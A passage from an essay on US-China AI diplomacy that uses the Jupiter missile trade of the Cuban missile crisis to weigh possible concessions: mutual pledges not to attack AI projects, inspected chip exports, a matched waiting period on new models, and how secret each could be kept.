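The Jupiter missiles were a convenient concession. They mattered to Khrushchev and had little military value to Kennedy, and removing them from Turkey did not help the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. A concession in AI that meets all three conditions would be difficult to find.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, much as Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. If neither government wanted to attack, both would give up little by promising, and the promise would address a real fear. Mazarr accepts, though, that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Kennedy made his pledge conditional, and an AI pledge could likewise hold only while both sides kept to agreed limits. An unconditional pledge would remove the threat that supporters of MAIM rely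 on to enforce those limits.

Chip sales would be a more tangible offer. Washington could allow some exports to data centres that inspectors could visit, and stop deliveries if China turned the inspectors away. This would give inspectors access they did not have before. But nobody could take back the chips already delivered, and they might help the project that had caused the alarm. Amodei would presumably object, since he opposes loosening export controls.

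A matching waiting period looks more promising. Both sides would accept the same delay, and neither would hand the other new hardware. The leading side would give up more than Kennedy did with the Jupiters, because its newest model is its most valuable one, but the delay would also slow the rival it was worried about. Both countries would have to accept inspectors in their data centres. Robert Kennedy had doubted that Americans would accept inspectors in Florida, and American companies might be just as unwilling to let Chinese officials near their best models.

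Some of these offers would be easier to keep secret than others. A president could privately promise to relax an export rule some months later, as Kennedy promised to remove the Jupiters. A shared waiting period could not stay secret for long, because thousands of employees would notice that they weren't allowed to use their company's newest model.
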